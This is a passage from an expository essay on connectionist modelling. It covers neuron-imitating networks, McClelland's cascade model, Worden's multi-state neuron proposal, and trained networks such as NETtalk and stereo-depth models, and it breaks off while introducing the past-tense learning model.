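Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by training networks to imitate it. They first used a standard simplified neuron that sums its inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires when it reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit could predict its spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. They then used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. Ordinary networks, even deep and wide ones, failed to imitate it. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it did not, this network rated the first as more likely to contain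 a spike about 99% of the time.

The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when nearby synapses have already raised the voltage. Without these receptors, one hidden layer was enough. ELSC, the team's research centre in Jerusalem, estimated in *In the Spotlight* that imitating one neuron takes about 600 to 900 standard units.

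These numbers depend on the kind of network as well as on the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that four layers come close to the best performance and that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million trainable parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) reached the same accuracy with about 53,000 parameters by giving their artificial neuron internal memories that fade at different rates. A version that first added up neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only about 8,000. The artificial neuron needed between 10 and 20 memories to be accurate, and those lasting around 25 milliseconds were the most useful. The seven-layer network was probably so large partly because it had no memory and had to recompute everything from a window of past inputs.

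The networks in all these studies imitated a simulated cell, and it is unclear how much of a neuron's capacity the brain uses. The studies are still good evidence against equating a unit with a neuron. They are weaker evidence against the PDP approach as a whole, because networks of simple units imitated the cell successfully. A unit may be closer to a patch of dendrite than to a whole neuron, in which case a brain could run a PDP model with far fewer neurons than the model has units.

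### McClelland's case for simple models

McClelland's defence of simplification would apply however complicated neurons turned out to be. He argued that a model is a tool for finding out what an idea implies, and that every added detail makes the model harder to understand. Even if computers could one day simulate the brain's subatomic particles, people would still need simpler models to understand it.

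His example was his own cascade model of 1979. Saul Sternberg had urged psychologists to think of the mind as finishing one stage of processing before starting the next. He had also proposed a way to identify the stages: if two changes to a task slow people down by amounts that simply add up, the changes probably affect different stages. McClelland asked what would happen if every stage kept passing on partial results. In his model, a unit's activity, a, moves towards its input, v, at a rate k:

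da/dt = k(v − a)

Here v is the weighted sum of the activities in the previous stage, and k is the same for all the units in a stage. Each stage lags behind its input by about 1/k. Suppose there are two stages, and a person responds when the second reaches half its final level. With some illustrative lags, the equation gives these response times:

| | Second stage lags by 200 ms | Second stage lags by 300 ms |
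| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage lags by 100 ms | 246 ms | 317 ms |
| First stage lags by 150 ms | 292 ms | 368 ms |

Slowing the first stage adds 46 milliseconds in one column and 51 in the other, a difference most experiments would miss. The effects are therefore almost exactly additive, as Sternberg's method requires, even though both stages are active at the same time. This means that additive effects do not prove that one stage ends before the next begins, which cognitive psychologists had not realised. McClelland could show this because he kept the model simple, with linear sums and no feedback.

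McClelland also acknowledged where the model failed. He had applied it only to average reaction times in standard experiments. In 1982 Ashby found that the model did not fit the spread of reaction times around the average, and Roberts and Sternberg reported further problems in 1993. McClelland suspected that he had oversimplified the sources of random variation, but in 2009 he still described this as a conjecture.

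The interactive activation model had a similar history. Dominic Massaro showed in 1989 that it gave the wrong pattern of results when two separate factors affected how people identify letters or speech sounds, and he blamed its feedback connections. In 1991 McClelland kept the feedback, added random variation, and got the right pattern. In both cases, other researchers found the fault by testing the model on data it had not been built to explain. McClelland's defence works best when somebody runs such tests, because a modeller cannot tell in advance which omissions are harmless.

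### Three meanings of "static"

A network can be called static because its weights stay fixed after training, because its activity does not develop over time, or because its units have no lasting internal state. A feed-forward network is static in all three senses, but other networks are not.

| Network | Weights fixed after training? | Activity develops over time? | Lasting state inside a unit? |
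| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling network | Usually | Yes, until it settles | No |
| Network with mapping units | Yes, but activity can switch connections on and off | Yes, until it settles | No |
| Elman's recurrent network | Yes | Yes, from word to word | No, but extra units store the previous pattern |
| Transformer | Yes, but the input sets how strongly words affect one another | Yes, as it adds words to a text | No |

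Settling networks show why it matters to distinguish changes in activity from changes in connections. In Marr and Poggio's stereo network, activity changes from round to round while the connections stay fixed. In McClelland and Rumelhart's memory model, the connection weights also change, because the network learns from every pattern it settles on.

Hinton's mapping units, which date from 1981, go further. Their purpose is to recognise a figure, such as a letter, whatever its orientation. One set of units detects features as they appear on the retina, and another represents them as they would appear if the figure were upright. Connections run from the retinal units to the upright units, and there is a mapping unit for each possible rotation. Each connection multiplies two activities:

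signal to upright feature = retinal feature × mapping unit

If either activity is zero, no signal passes. Turning on one mapping unit therefore configures the network for one rotation without changing any weights.

The network can also find the rotation. Suppose it has a unit for only one figure, an arrow pointing up, and is shown an arrow pointing right. It starts with three mapping units active at 1/3 each, for no turn, a quarter turn clockwise and a quarter turn anticlockwise. The retinal feature "right" then sends 1/3 to each of the upright features "right", "down" and "up". Only "up" belongs to the figure the network has a unit for, and that unit raises the activation of "up" to, say, 2/3. Each mapping unit now receives the product of the activations of the two features it links, which is 1 × 2/3 for the anticlockwise unit and 1 × 1/3 for the others. If the mapping units compete, the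 anticlockwise one wins, and the network has identified both the figure and its rotation, whereas a conventional program would try the rotations one after another.

Hinton's scheme can handle only one figure at a time. Another PDP model used similar multiplying connections to send copies of stored connection strengths to several local networks, which could then process different parts of a display at once.

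In 1990, Jeffrey Elman, another member of the PDP group, described a network that takes in a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it copies the pattern on its hidden units to a set of context units, which feed into the hidden units along with the next word. The same word can therefore have different effects depending on what came before. The network carries information forward even though its weights are fixed and its units have no memory of their own.

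Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use a mechanism called attention that is closer to Hinton's mapping units. For each word, the network uses fixed weights to compute three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. How well one word's query matches another's key determines how much of the second word's value reaches the first, so two words may affect each other strongly in one sentence and hardly at all in another. A transformer does not settle, but when it generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

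The units in these networks have no lasting internal state, while the memories in Spieler and colleagues' artificial neuron suggest that real neurons do have one. But since 1997, engineers have also trained networks with a recurrent unit called the LSTM, which has its own memory. Spieler and colleagues trained an LSTM network for comparison, and it imitated the pyramidal neuron with about 266,000 parameters.

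### Diluted signals in the fly brain

In *Multi-State Neurons*, Worden (2025) also accuses connectionists of ignoring Marr's upper levels. He uses "static" mainly for networks of simple on-off neurons whose pattern of connections is fixed. He starts from the task, as Marr advised, and roughly estimates that a mammal's brain has to perform about 100 partly independent classifications every second, each with up to 20 inputs. The results have to form trees, since a body has limbs and a limb has digits.

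Worden then asks whether the wiring of a real brain suits this task. He analysed the connectome of the adult fruit fly, a map of the neurons in its brain and the synapses between them. He puts the brain at about 65,000 neurons and 130 million synapses, though the usual estimate is nearer 140,000 neurons. By his count, the average neuron receives input from 53 others. For each connected pair, he calculated the share of the receiving neuron's input synapses that come from the sending neuron, which he called the dilution factor. Its median is 0.7%, its mean is 1.8%, and only a tenth of the values exceed 6.5%.

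In a loop of three neurons, each feeding the next, the dilution multiplies. The product of the three shares averages about 1 in 100,000, and a neuron belongs to 300 such loops on average. Yet published diagrams of neural circuits often show a few units driving one another. Worden argues that background activity would drown out the signals in such circuits. If every neuron that received a signal fired, the signal would reach about half the brain after three synapses and nearly all of it after five.

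This is a fair challenge to the diagrams, but a much weaker one to PDP networks. Each neuron's shares must add up to 100%, so if neurons have 53 inputs on average, the mean share must be about 1/53, or 1.9%. The mean dilution factor therefore adds little to the fact that neurons have many inputs. Rumelhart and McClelland had started from this fact and concluded that decisions must come from many units acting together, and in a distributed representation all 53 inputs carry part of the message.

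Even if a single input did carry the message, the dilution factor would exaggerate the problem. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the combined fluctuation of 52 equal inputs is only about seven times that of one. The background would also be weaker if most neurons were silent most of the time. Worden mentions this possibility in a footnote, but asks what such neurons would be doing.

He also considered whether groups of similar neurons might carry each signal together. He scored pairs of neurons from 0 to 1 on how similar their inputs were and how similar their outputs were, then multiplied the two scores. Of 8,000 neurons he sampled, about 7,500 had no match with a combined score above 0.6. This test is demanding, since a pair that scored 0.75 on both inputs and outputs would fail with 0.56. The data are also limited. The researchers who mapped the brain could identify the neurons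 on both sides of only about one synapse in ten, so at least half the connections in Worden's analysis are based on no more than two identified synapses. With so few, neurons that connect to the same cells could look quite different.

### Trees and multi-state neurons

Worden also argues that fixed wiring would need far too many neurons to represent trees. A description of a tree's structure lists its parts and which properties are recorded for each. If this description takes M bits, there are about 2^M possible structures, and if each has its own set of neurons, the number of sets grows exponentially with M.

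If three properties may or may not be recorded at each of a tree's seven nodes, there are 21 yes-or-no choices and 2,097,152 possible trees. A network can represent them all with one full tree of 21 slots, leaving the unused slots silent, instead of using a separate set of neurons for each tree. Worden rejects this solution as very inefficient. It does waste neurons, and a full tree with two branches at every node roughly doubles in size with each extra level. Moving a part from one slot to another is also difficult, which is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about structured thoughts. Still, the exponential growth that Worden describes comes from giving every possible tree its own neurons, which is the opposite of a distributed representation.

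His alternative is a neuron that can switch between many states. Its controlling synapses would send chemical messengers to the cell body. Reactions there would release other messengers, which would travel back out and turn off some of the other synapses. With N messengers, a neuron could have up to 2^N states. In any one state, only two or three of its 50 or so input neurons might have an effect, which would solve the dilution problem. The brain could also build trees from whichever neurons were free, so a tree with four nodes and 12 properties would take just 16 neurons.

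The design saves neurons but needs many connections, because every neuron in the region must have a potential connection to every other. Sixteen neurons would need 240 one-way connections, and 1,600 would need about 2.6 million. In Worden's own data, the average fly neuron receives input from only 53 others.

Speed is a bigger problem. The messengers would have to travel about half a millimetre along a dendrite at no more than a hundredth of a millimetre per second, which takes at least 50 seconds each way. Worden accepts that this may be too slow for immediate reactions and suggests it could serve memory and learning. But his main example is object recognition, and a brain that has to classify 100 things a second can't spend a minute building a tree for each one. Hinton's mapping units also switch connections on and off, and they do it while the network settles.

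Worden acknowledges that he has no new experimental evidence for the idea, that he has not tested it in a working model, and that there may be a fundamental objection to it. He wants neuroscientists to look for such neurons. The more general idea that chemistry could reconfigure a network is plausible enough, and Rumelhart and McClelland allowed for something like it in 1986.

Worden also misdescribes how most artificial networks learn. He calls their learning Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. In its simplest form, a Hebbian rule strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together:

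Δw = ε × sending unit's activity × receiving unit's activity

Back-propagation replaces the receiving unit's activity in the Hebbian rule with that unit's error derivative, and reverses the sign. If two units are active together and the output is exactly right, the Hebbian rule still strengthens the connection between them, while back-propagation does not change it.

The mistake affects Worden's argument, because he suggests that networks learn slowly since each synapse changes according to local activity, whether or not that activity is relevant to the task. Back-propagation changes each weight according to how it affected the final error, so it does take relevance into account. If such networks learn too slowly to be models of animals, there must be another reason. The error signal that makes this possible also led neuroscientists to doubt that brains could use back-propagation.

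## Training a network first and explaining it afterwards

Marr and Poggio wrote down the rules for matching two images before they wired up a network to apply them. From the mid-1980s many modellers worked in the opposite direction. They chose a network, trained it until it could do a task, and then studied it to find out how it did so. This network-first method has four steps:

1. Set-up: choose an architecture (how many units, in which layers, with which connections), a code that turns inputs and outputs into patterns of activity, a set of examples, and an error measure that puts a number on how wrong an output is.
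2. Training: adjust the weights until the error stops falling.
3. Testing: present new examples, to find out whether the network has picked up something general or only stored the old ones.
4. Analysis: record what the hidden units respond to, damage the network or retrain it, and work out what it computes and how.

An engineer who only wants a working device can stop after testing. A scientist who wants to explain an ability cannot.

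Worden summed up the connectionist attitude to Marr's computational and algorithmic levels as "Let's not bother with levels 1 and 2". On his account, connectionists simply tried out some networks to "see what works". This describes training and testing well enough, but it leaves out the analysis and implies that setting up a network took no thought. French and Thomas (2015) were more measured, writing that some overenthusiastic researchers and philosophers did shift their attention almost entirely to the implementation level in the mid-1980s, but that most connectionists were not nearly so extreme.

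The closest thing to the repudiation Worden describes comes from *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), by Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, and Terrence Sejnowski, who helped to build two of the networks described below. They decided that Marr's "dream" of three levels "must be left behind". They objected that Marr had treated the levels as independent, although he had actually called them loosely coupled, and that a brain has many levels of organisation, from membranes to whole systems, each with its own task to describe. Churchland and Sejnowski therefore no longer limited the levels to three, but they still asked what a system computes, and their view called for more descriptions of tasks. They also wrote that the task and the brain both matter crucially in narrowing down which networks to explore.

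### What kind of method it is

Back-propagation calculates the corrections to a network's weights in a single backward pass, rather than finding them by trial and error. NETtalk, a network that learned to read aloud, has 18,629 adjustable weights, so nudging each one in turn to see whether the error fell would take 18,629 test runs for one round of corrections. Modellers do use trial and error to choose the set-up. NETtalk's builders tried different numbers of hidden units and different amounts of text, and recorded the scores.

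Analysing a trained network resembles recording from nerve cells, as Churchland and Sejnowski pointed out. They called NETtalk a fortunate "preparation", the physiologist's word for tissue made ready for an experiment, because one can measure how every unit responds to every input. A modeller can also retrain the network from new random weights and see which results recur, which nobody can do with a brain.

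Explaining a trained network also differs from taking apart a device that somebody designed. A mechanic examining a cash register can assume that each wheel has a job, because a designer gave it one. Nobody assigned jobs to the network's hidden units, so the analyst may find that a job belongs to a whole group of units, or that the work doesn't divide up neatly. On the other hand, the analyst knows exactly which errors the training reduced, while the mechanic may not know what the machine was for.

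### The case for building first

The argument for the method has three premises:

1. For many abilities, nobody can state beforehand exactly what function people compute, or by what procedure.
2. Training can nevertheless produce a network that has the ability.
3. Modellers can analyse that network and work out what it computes and how.

If all three are true, building a network first can lead to explanations that studying the task alone might never have produced. This approach has to be judged by its results, as does Marr's advice to start at the computational level.

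Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, described a visual problem that modellers could solve without training a network. When the two eyes see images that cannot match, such as vertical stripes in one and horizontal stripes in the other, people see the images alternately, typically for about a second each. Modellers could easily guess a mechanism for this. Neurons for the two eyes inhibit each other, and the active one silences the other until the inhibition weakens and the silenced one takes over. Sejnowski and Lehky described an electronic equivalent with two transistors, which alternated much as people's vision does. But they had no obvious way to begin building a network that could recover the shape of a surface from its shading, so they turned to back-propagation.

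Rumelhart did the most to establish the second premise, but it once looked false to him. McClelland recalled that Rumelhart first tried back-propagation on exclusive-or, using a desktop computer about a thousand times slower than the one McClelland had in 2008. After several hours it had not solved the problem, and Rumelhart thought the method wasn't working. A year or so later he tried again on a faster machine, which found a solution after running overnight.

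In 1961 Rosenblatt reported simulations of a procedure for training the connections into hidden units. The simulations showed a slight effect in the right direction, but computer time was too expensive for him to try improvements. The IBM 704 he used would have taken a year to do calculations that a desktop computer did in less than ten seconds in 2008.

A modeller who knows nothing about a task can learn something when training succeeds but very little when it fails, because it is hard to know why it failed. The task may be beyond the network, the learning method may be wrong, or the modeller may have given up too soon. For exclusive-or, one can rule out the first explanation because weights that work are easy to write down. Nobody had such weights for shading or reading.

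### Clark's inversion and Dawson's advice

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark considered how connectionism changes the order of explanation. A competence model, in his terms, describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem, as a grammar does, without specifying which procedure carries it out. In the classical approach, researchers first find the competence model and then look for a procedure that fits it. Connectionists start with a working network and derive the abstract description by analyzing it.

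Clark's later *Dealing in Futures* put the point more sharply, arguing that the habit of starting from a symbolic competence theory rests on illegitimate assumptions. Someone who starts with a theory written in terms of nouns and verbs will look for inner states that stand for nouns and verbs, and may overlook a system that divides up the work differently.

Clark also thought that the method changes what cognitive science has to explain. Jerry Fodor had argued that learning can only recombine representations that a mind has from birth. On that view, the main job is to find out what the mature representations are. Clark argued that trained networks show that learning can produce new representations, whether or not brains use back-propagation. He expected researchers to focus increasingly on where representations come from.

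Clark's inversion keeps Marr's top level and changes only what researchers find first. They still have to analyse the network after training it.

In *Architectural Connectionism*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, the psychologist Michael Dawson calls this method synthetic psychology because the researcher first builds something and then takes it apart. He advises modellers who want to discover unexpected representations to build in as few assumptions about them as possible. But a network with too many hidden units tends to develop detectors for peculiarities of its training examples, and it may do badly on new ones. Dawson therefore recommends looking for the simplest network that reliably learns the task, which sometimes needs no hidden units.

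Like Berkeley, Dawson wants researchers who find something in a network to check whether people (or animals) use it too. The evidence is the same as in older cognitive psychology: which problems are harder, what intermediate states a system goes through, and what mistakes it makes.

### NETtalk

English spelling is a good test for a learning network because it has patterns worth learning, but their many exceptions make it hard. The letter a is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial reading machine of the 1980s, looked up common and irregular words in a table of about a million bits and applied rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) replaced the table and the rules with one trained network, NETtalk.

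NETtalk takes in seven characters at a time and is trained to produce the sound of the middle one. If the window covers the words "a cat", with the c in the middle, the correct output is /k/. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one of them is on. The network therefore has 203 input units, along with 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Of the output units, 21 stand mostly for features of speech, such as where in the mouth a sound is made or whether the vocal cords vibrate, and five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. There are 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections between the layers, and one adjustable threshold for each of the 309 units brings the total to 18,629.

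Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the network's output with the code for each speech sound and took the closest match as its answer. They trained some networks on a transcript of a first-grade child talking and others on words from a pocket dictionary.

| Training | Test | Correct sounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 words of the child's speech, 50 passes | The same words | 95% |
| The same | The child's next 439 words | 78% |
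| 1,000 common words, no hidden units | The same words | 82% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same words | 98% |
| The same | Dictionary of 20,012 words, without further training | 77% |
| The same, then five passes through the dictionary | The same dictionary | 90% |

The network with no hidden units scored 82%, which suggests that much of English pronunciation needs only a weighted sum of the letters. This fits Dawson's advice to try the simplest network first. The scores for new words are less impressive than they look, because they count sounds rather than whole words. If mistakes were independent, a network that got 78% of sounds right would get every sound right in only about 29% of five-sound words.

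Sejnowski and Rosenberg played the network's output through DECtalk's speech synthesiser during training. At first the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. Then it learned where words begin and end, and produced what sounded like made-up words. After ten passes through the text, a listener could understand the speech. The network learned the hard c of "cat" before the soft c of "city", which was about half as common in the training words. Children also have trouble with the soft c.

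Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated how much information NETtalk could store, to find out whether it had merely memorised its words. Random changes of up to 0.5 in the weights had little effect on its performance, so about four bits are enough to specify each weight. The whole network therefore holds less than 80,000 bits, while the dictionary, with its stress marks, took nearly two million. This comparison somewhat overstates how compactly the network stored the dictionary, since the dictionary contains no mistakes and the network made many. Still, the network could not have stored 20,000 words individually.

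### What the hidden units had learned

About a fifth of NETtalk's hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious meaning, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore analyzed the units together. They calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units for 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as c with /k/, then used cluster analysis to group the resulting 79 lists of 80 numbers.

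Cluster analysis joins the most similar lists first and then joins the resulting groups. Suppose there were two hidden units, with average activities of (0.9, 0.2) for the a in "bat", (0.8, 0.3) for the a in "bake" and (0.1, 0.9) for the c in "cat". The distance between the two a's is 0.14, while the c is 1.06 from one and 0.92 from the other. The analysis would join the two a's first and add the c much later. Repeating this for all 79 pairings produces a tree.

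In NETtalk's tree, vowels and consonants formed two completely separate branches. The vowels were grouped mainly by letter, so the various sounds of the letter "a" were together, while the consonants were grouped more by sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network matched a unit in another, but the trees were nearly the same. Churchland and Sejnowski added that the consonant groupings varied more between networks than the vowel groupings did.

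This is good evidence for the third premise, since the analysis found an organisation that nobody had programmed and that did not depend on the starting weights. It also suggests studying groups of cells in a brain, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg thought that the properties that stay constant would belong to these groups and that a map of individual synapses might not reveal them.

However, if the categories in such a tree are already present in the data, finding them among the hidden units may reveal little about what the network has added. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered analyses of this kind in light of work by Finch and Chater, who had extracted similarly meaningful categories of words from simple statistics of text.

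Another reason for caution with NETtalk is that the modellers' own code for sounds contains some of the structure in the tree. It describes vowels by height (high, medium or low), a feature that ordinary consonants lack. The sounds /p/ and /b/, which lay close together in the tree, differ only in the output unit for vibration of the vocal cords. So do the two "th" sounds in "thesis" and "these", which the network often confused. But /p/ and the vowel in "boat" differ in five units, so mistaking one for the other produces five times the squared error. It is therefore unsurprising that the network's mistakes mostly sounded similar to the right answers. However, the code does not require vowels to be grouped by letter and consonants by sound, so the modellers did learn something new from finding this grouping.

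Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not offer NETtalk as a model of how children learn to read. Children can already talk and know whole words when they start learning to read, while the network had to learn everything in one stage and had no units for words.

### Units that looked like edge detectors

Marr had suspected that people recover shape from shading with some simplified version of Horn's equations. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to do a simple form of this task. The task is difficult because the brightness of a surface depends on the light and the surface's reflectance as well as on its shape.

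Lehky and Sejnowski trained the network to compute the principal curvatures, the greatest and least curvature at a point on a surface. For a drinks can with a radius of 3 centimetres, these are 1/3 per centimetre around the side and zero along the length. The two directions are always at right angles. The network had 122 input units, modelled on the cells that supply the visual cortex, each of which responds to a small spot lighter or darker than its surroundings. It had 27 hidden units, and its 24 output units together represented the curvatures and their direction. The training images showed smooth, simply curved surfaces lit from various directions, and the network learned to compute the curvatures whatever the direction of the light.

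Lehky and Sejnowski then mapped each hidden unit's receptive field, the pattern of light that excites or inhibits it. Many of the hidden units responded best to bars or edges at a particular angle, like the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in the visual cortex of cats in 1962. Physiologists had generally assumed that such cells detect the boundaries of objects, but the network's task was to measure the curvature of smooth surfaces, with no boundaries to find. Even the output units, when tested with bars of light, resembled a known type of cortical cell that stops responding if a bar is too long.

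So one cannot tell what a unit is for just from what excites it (its receptive field). One also needs to know what it affects, which Lehky and Sejnowski called its projective field. For example, a unit that responds to a bright vertical bar helps to measure curvature if it excites units that stand for "curved from side to side", but the same unit would detect edges if it excited a unit that stands for "an object ends here".

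Churchland and Sejnowski pointed out a weakness in the edge-detector theory. Boundaries take up little of most images, so if most cells in the visual cortex only detected boundaries, most of them would be idle most of the time. The network shows that such cells could be doing something useful with the shading between boundaries, but it doesn't prove that they are, because, as the network also shows, similar receptive fields don't establish a similar function. Churchland and Sejnowski proposed testing the idea by recording from real cells while an animal views curved surfaces.

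This is a strong result for the network-first method, because it corrected an inference that physiologists had found natural for 25 years. It also supports Marr. Lehky and Sejnowski had chosen the task themselves, and only for that reason knew that the hidden units were not there to detect edges. A researcher who examined the trained network without knowing its task might well have concluded that they were.

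### Learning to see depth

Stereo vision allows the most direct comparison with Marr, because he and Poggio had derived a network for it from three rules about surfaces. In 1992, Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton published a trained alternative in *Self-organizing neural network that discovers surfaces in random-dot stereograms*. They gave neighbouring patches of a stereogram to separate groups of units, each with its own output, and trained the groups to agree, without supplying the correct depth for any image.

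With two groups, whose outputs are a and b, training increases the quantity

I = ½ log₂ [ V(a + b) / V(a − b) ]

where V is the variance, a measure of how much something changes from one image to the next. If each output consists of a shared signal plus some noise of its own, I measures in bits how much information the two outputs together carry about the signal. When two equally variable outputs have nothing in common, their sum and difference vary equally and I is zero. Suppose instead that the shared signal has a variance of 1 and the noise in each output a variance of 0.1. The sum then has a variance of 4.2 and the difference 0.2, so I is ½ log₂ 21, or about 2.2 bits. Outputs that never changed would agree perfectly, but they would gain nothing, because their sum would not vary either.

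In a random-dot stereogram, the dots in one patch cannot be predicted from the dots in the next, but neighbouring patches share depth because they usually belong to the same surface. The groups could therefore agree only by responding to disparity, which they learned to do.

Becker and Hinton's network had no built-in procedure for matching dots, which is a point in favour of training. But its training measure required neighbouring patches to agree, which is much the same as Marr and Poggio's continuity rule that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. Marr and Poggio had built that rule into their network's connections.

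A more recent network led to a change in the theory of the task. In *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, Nuno Goncalves and Andrew Welchman (2017) trained a network to judge depth in natural images and then examined how it did so. Marr had defined the problem as finding the correct matches between the two eyes' images, but the trained network also used mismatches. If a surface at a certain depth would pair a light patch in one eye with a dark patch in the other, that mismatch is evidence against that depth, even before the network has found a good match at another depth.

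This approach helps explain an old puzzle about stereograms in which every dot that is black for one eye is white for the other. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to these dots, with their usual preference for certain disparities weakened and inverted, although people generally see no clear depth. Under Marr and Poggio's compatibility rule, the dots cannot match, so cells that detect matches should not respond. Goncalves and Welchman's network reproduced both the cells' responses and the lack of clear depth. They then wrote its computation as a simple formula and argued that detecting only correct matches is not the best way to use the information in two images.

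Their work comes closer than any of the earlier examples to completing the inversion that Clark described. They arrived at an explicit theory of what a stereo system should compute and why, and it conflicts with Marr's. But they also relied on a general theory of efficient coding to reach it, so it did not come from the network alone.

### The theory inside the set-up

Becker and Hinton's training measure points to the main objection to the network-first method. Anyone who chooses the examples, the code and the error measure has already made assumptions about the task. The modeller has a theory of it from the outset, and has merely left it unstated. The examples above contain many such assumptions:

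| Network | Choice in the set-up | What it assumes about the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NETtalk | A window of seven characters | Nearby letters largely settle how to pronounce a letter |
| NETtalk | Outputs that stand for features of speech | Sounds made in similar ways are similar |
| Shading network | Curvature as the target | Curvature is worth knowing about a surface |
| Becker and Hinton's network | Agreement between neighbouring patches | Depth mostly changes smoothly |

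Some of these assumptions came from earlier studies of the task. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the seven-letter window partly to keep training down to a few days and partly because Lucassen and Mercer's 1984 measurements had shown that nearby letters carry a good deal of information about a letter's pronunciation. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also had to line up each word with its sounds by hand or by rule before training, inserting a special symbol for silent letters, so that "phone" had five outputs for its five letters. They acknowledged that the input and output codes gave the network a kind of innate knowledge.

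Worden makes a related point by distinguishing data from metadata, which specifies which variables matter. A bee learning about flowers has to learn that certain colours, shapes and smells matter and that it can ignore the rest. Worden complains that artificial networks do not separate the two kinds of knowledge. In NETtalk, though, the modellers supplied much of the metadata themselves by deciding that three letters on either side mattered and that the subject of the sentence did not. A network with that window can never use grammar to learn whether "read" is in the past tense.

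Defenders of the method can accept all this but reply that the theory built into a network's set-up is weaker than one of Marr's and easier to revise. NETtalk's codes contain very little about English. As Sejnowski and Rosenberg pointed out, the same network could have learned any language with the same letters and sounds, so the facts about English had to come from the examples. Marr and Poggio's rules determined which connections in their stereo network should excite and which should inhibit, whereas nobody had to decide this for any weight in NETtalk. The assumptions are also easy to change. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, for example, tried windows of three to eleven letters. With eleven, a network reached 97.5% accuracy after 55 passes through the training words, compared with 95% for seven.

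That is a reasonable defence of NETtalk, but a weaker one of Becker and Hinton's network, which depends mainly on the assumption about depth. If neighbouring patches were unrelated, the network would have had nothing to learn. Easy revision also has a drawback, because someone who keeps adjusting a set-up until the score improves can end up with a successful assumption but without the reason for it that Marr's top level requires. The better score for eleven letters, for example, shows that a wider context helps, but not which of the extra letters matter or why.

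Modellers can choose to give reasons for what they train a network to compute. Sejnowski and Lehky explained that curvature was a sensible target for the shading network because it carries information about the shape of a surface and stays the same whichever coordinates one uses to describe the surface. They also cited Pentland, who had shown in 1984 that a small patch of an image contains a significant amount of information about curvature. So before they used training to find a procedure, they had said what the network should compute, why it was worth computing, and why the input might be sufficient.

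## A test case: learning the English past tense

The most disputed of the early trained networks turned English verbs into their past tenses. Rumelhart and McClelland built it for the PDP volumes to show that children might learn part of grammar without learning rules. Much of the argument was about the set-up, especially how they coded the sounds of words and the order in which they presented the verbs.

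### From "went" to "goed" and back

Children learning English first use a handful of past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs, and usually get them right, such as "came", "got" and "went". As they pick up more verbs, most of them regular, they begin to say "comed" and "goed", and sometimes "camed" and "wented". Later they return to the correct forms, over several years. These stages overlap a good deal, and a child may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in a single conversation.

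Children can also inflect verbs they have never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko taught children invented words and found that those who learned to call an action "ricking" tended to say that somebody "ricked". Psychologists call this kind of experiment a wug test, after another of her words. Since adults don't say "goed" or "ricked", the children can't be repeating what they have heard. Many researchers concluded that children work out a rule, "add -ed", and store it in a form they can't put into words.

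In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that behaviour can follow a rule that isn't stored anywhere in the mind. They compared such behaviour to the regular shape of a honeycomb, which comes from balls of wax pressing on one another.

### Verbs as overlapping triples

A spoken word is a sequence of sounds, but a layer of input units has no order. Rumelhart and McClelland handled this by breaking each word into overlapping triples, an idea from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. "Came" becomes start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. Because neighbouring triples share two sounds, one can usually reconstruct the word from the unordered set.

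With 35 different sounds there are about 45,000 possible triples, so a network with one input and one output unit for each would need about two billion connections. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore used units for triples of features. One such unit responded to any vowel between two consonants that block the mouth, so "came" and many other words activated it. Each triple of sounds turned on 16 of these units. It also turned on most of a set of similar units, so that learning about one verb would spread more readily to others. The network had 460 input units, 460 output units, 211,600 connections between them and no hidden units.

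An output unit adds up the weights from the active input units, and the further the total exceeds its threshold, the more likely the unit is to come on. Training used Rosenblatt's rule for perceptrons. If an output unit is off when it should be on, every weight from an active input unit rises by 1 and the threshold falls by 1. If it is on when it should be off, those weights fall by 1 and the threshold rises by 1. If it is right, nothing changes.

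Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Finally, they tested the network on 86 rarer verbs without further training.

### How "taked" comes and goes

A made-up example shows how weights can produce a regular ending. Its single output unit stands for an added t sound, as at the end of "walked". One input unit responds to any verb that ends in a voiceless consonant, such as k or p, and each verb also has its own input unit. All weights start at 0, and the output unit comes on whenever its total input is above a fixed threshold of 0.

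At first the training set contains only "take". The total is 0, so the unit correctly stays off. (Other output units handle the vowel change in "took".) Training then adds three regular verbs and goes through all four in the order shown.

| Verb | First sweep | Second sweep | Third sweep |
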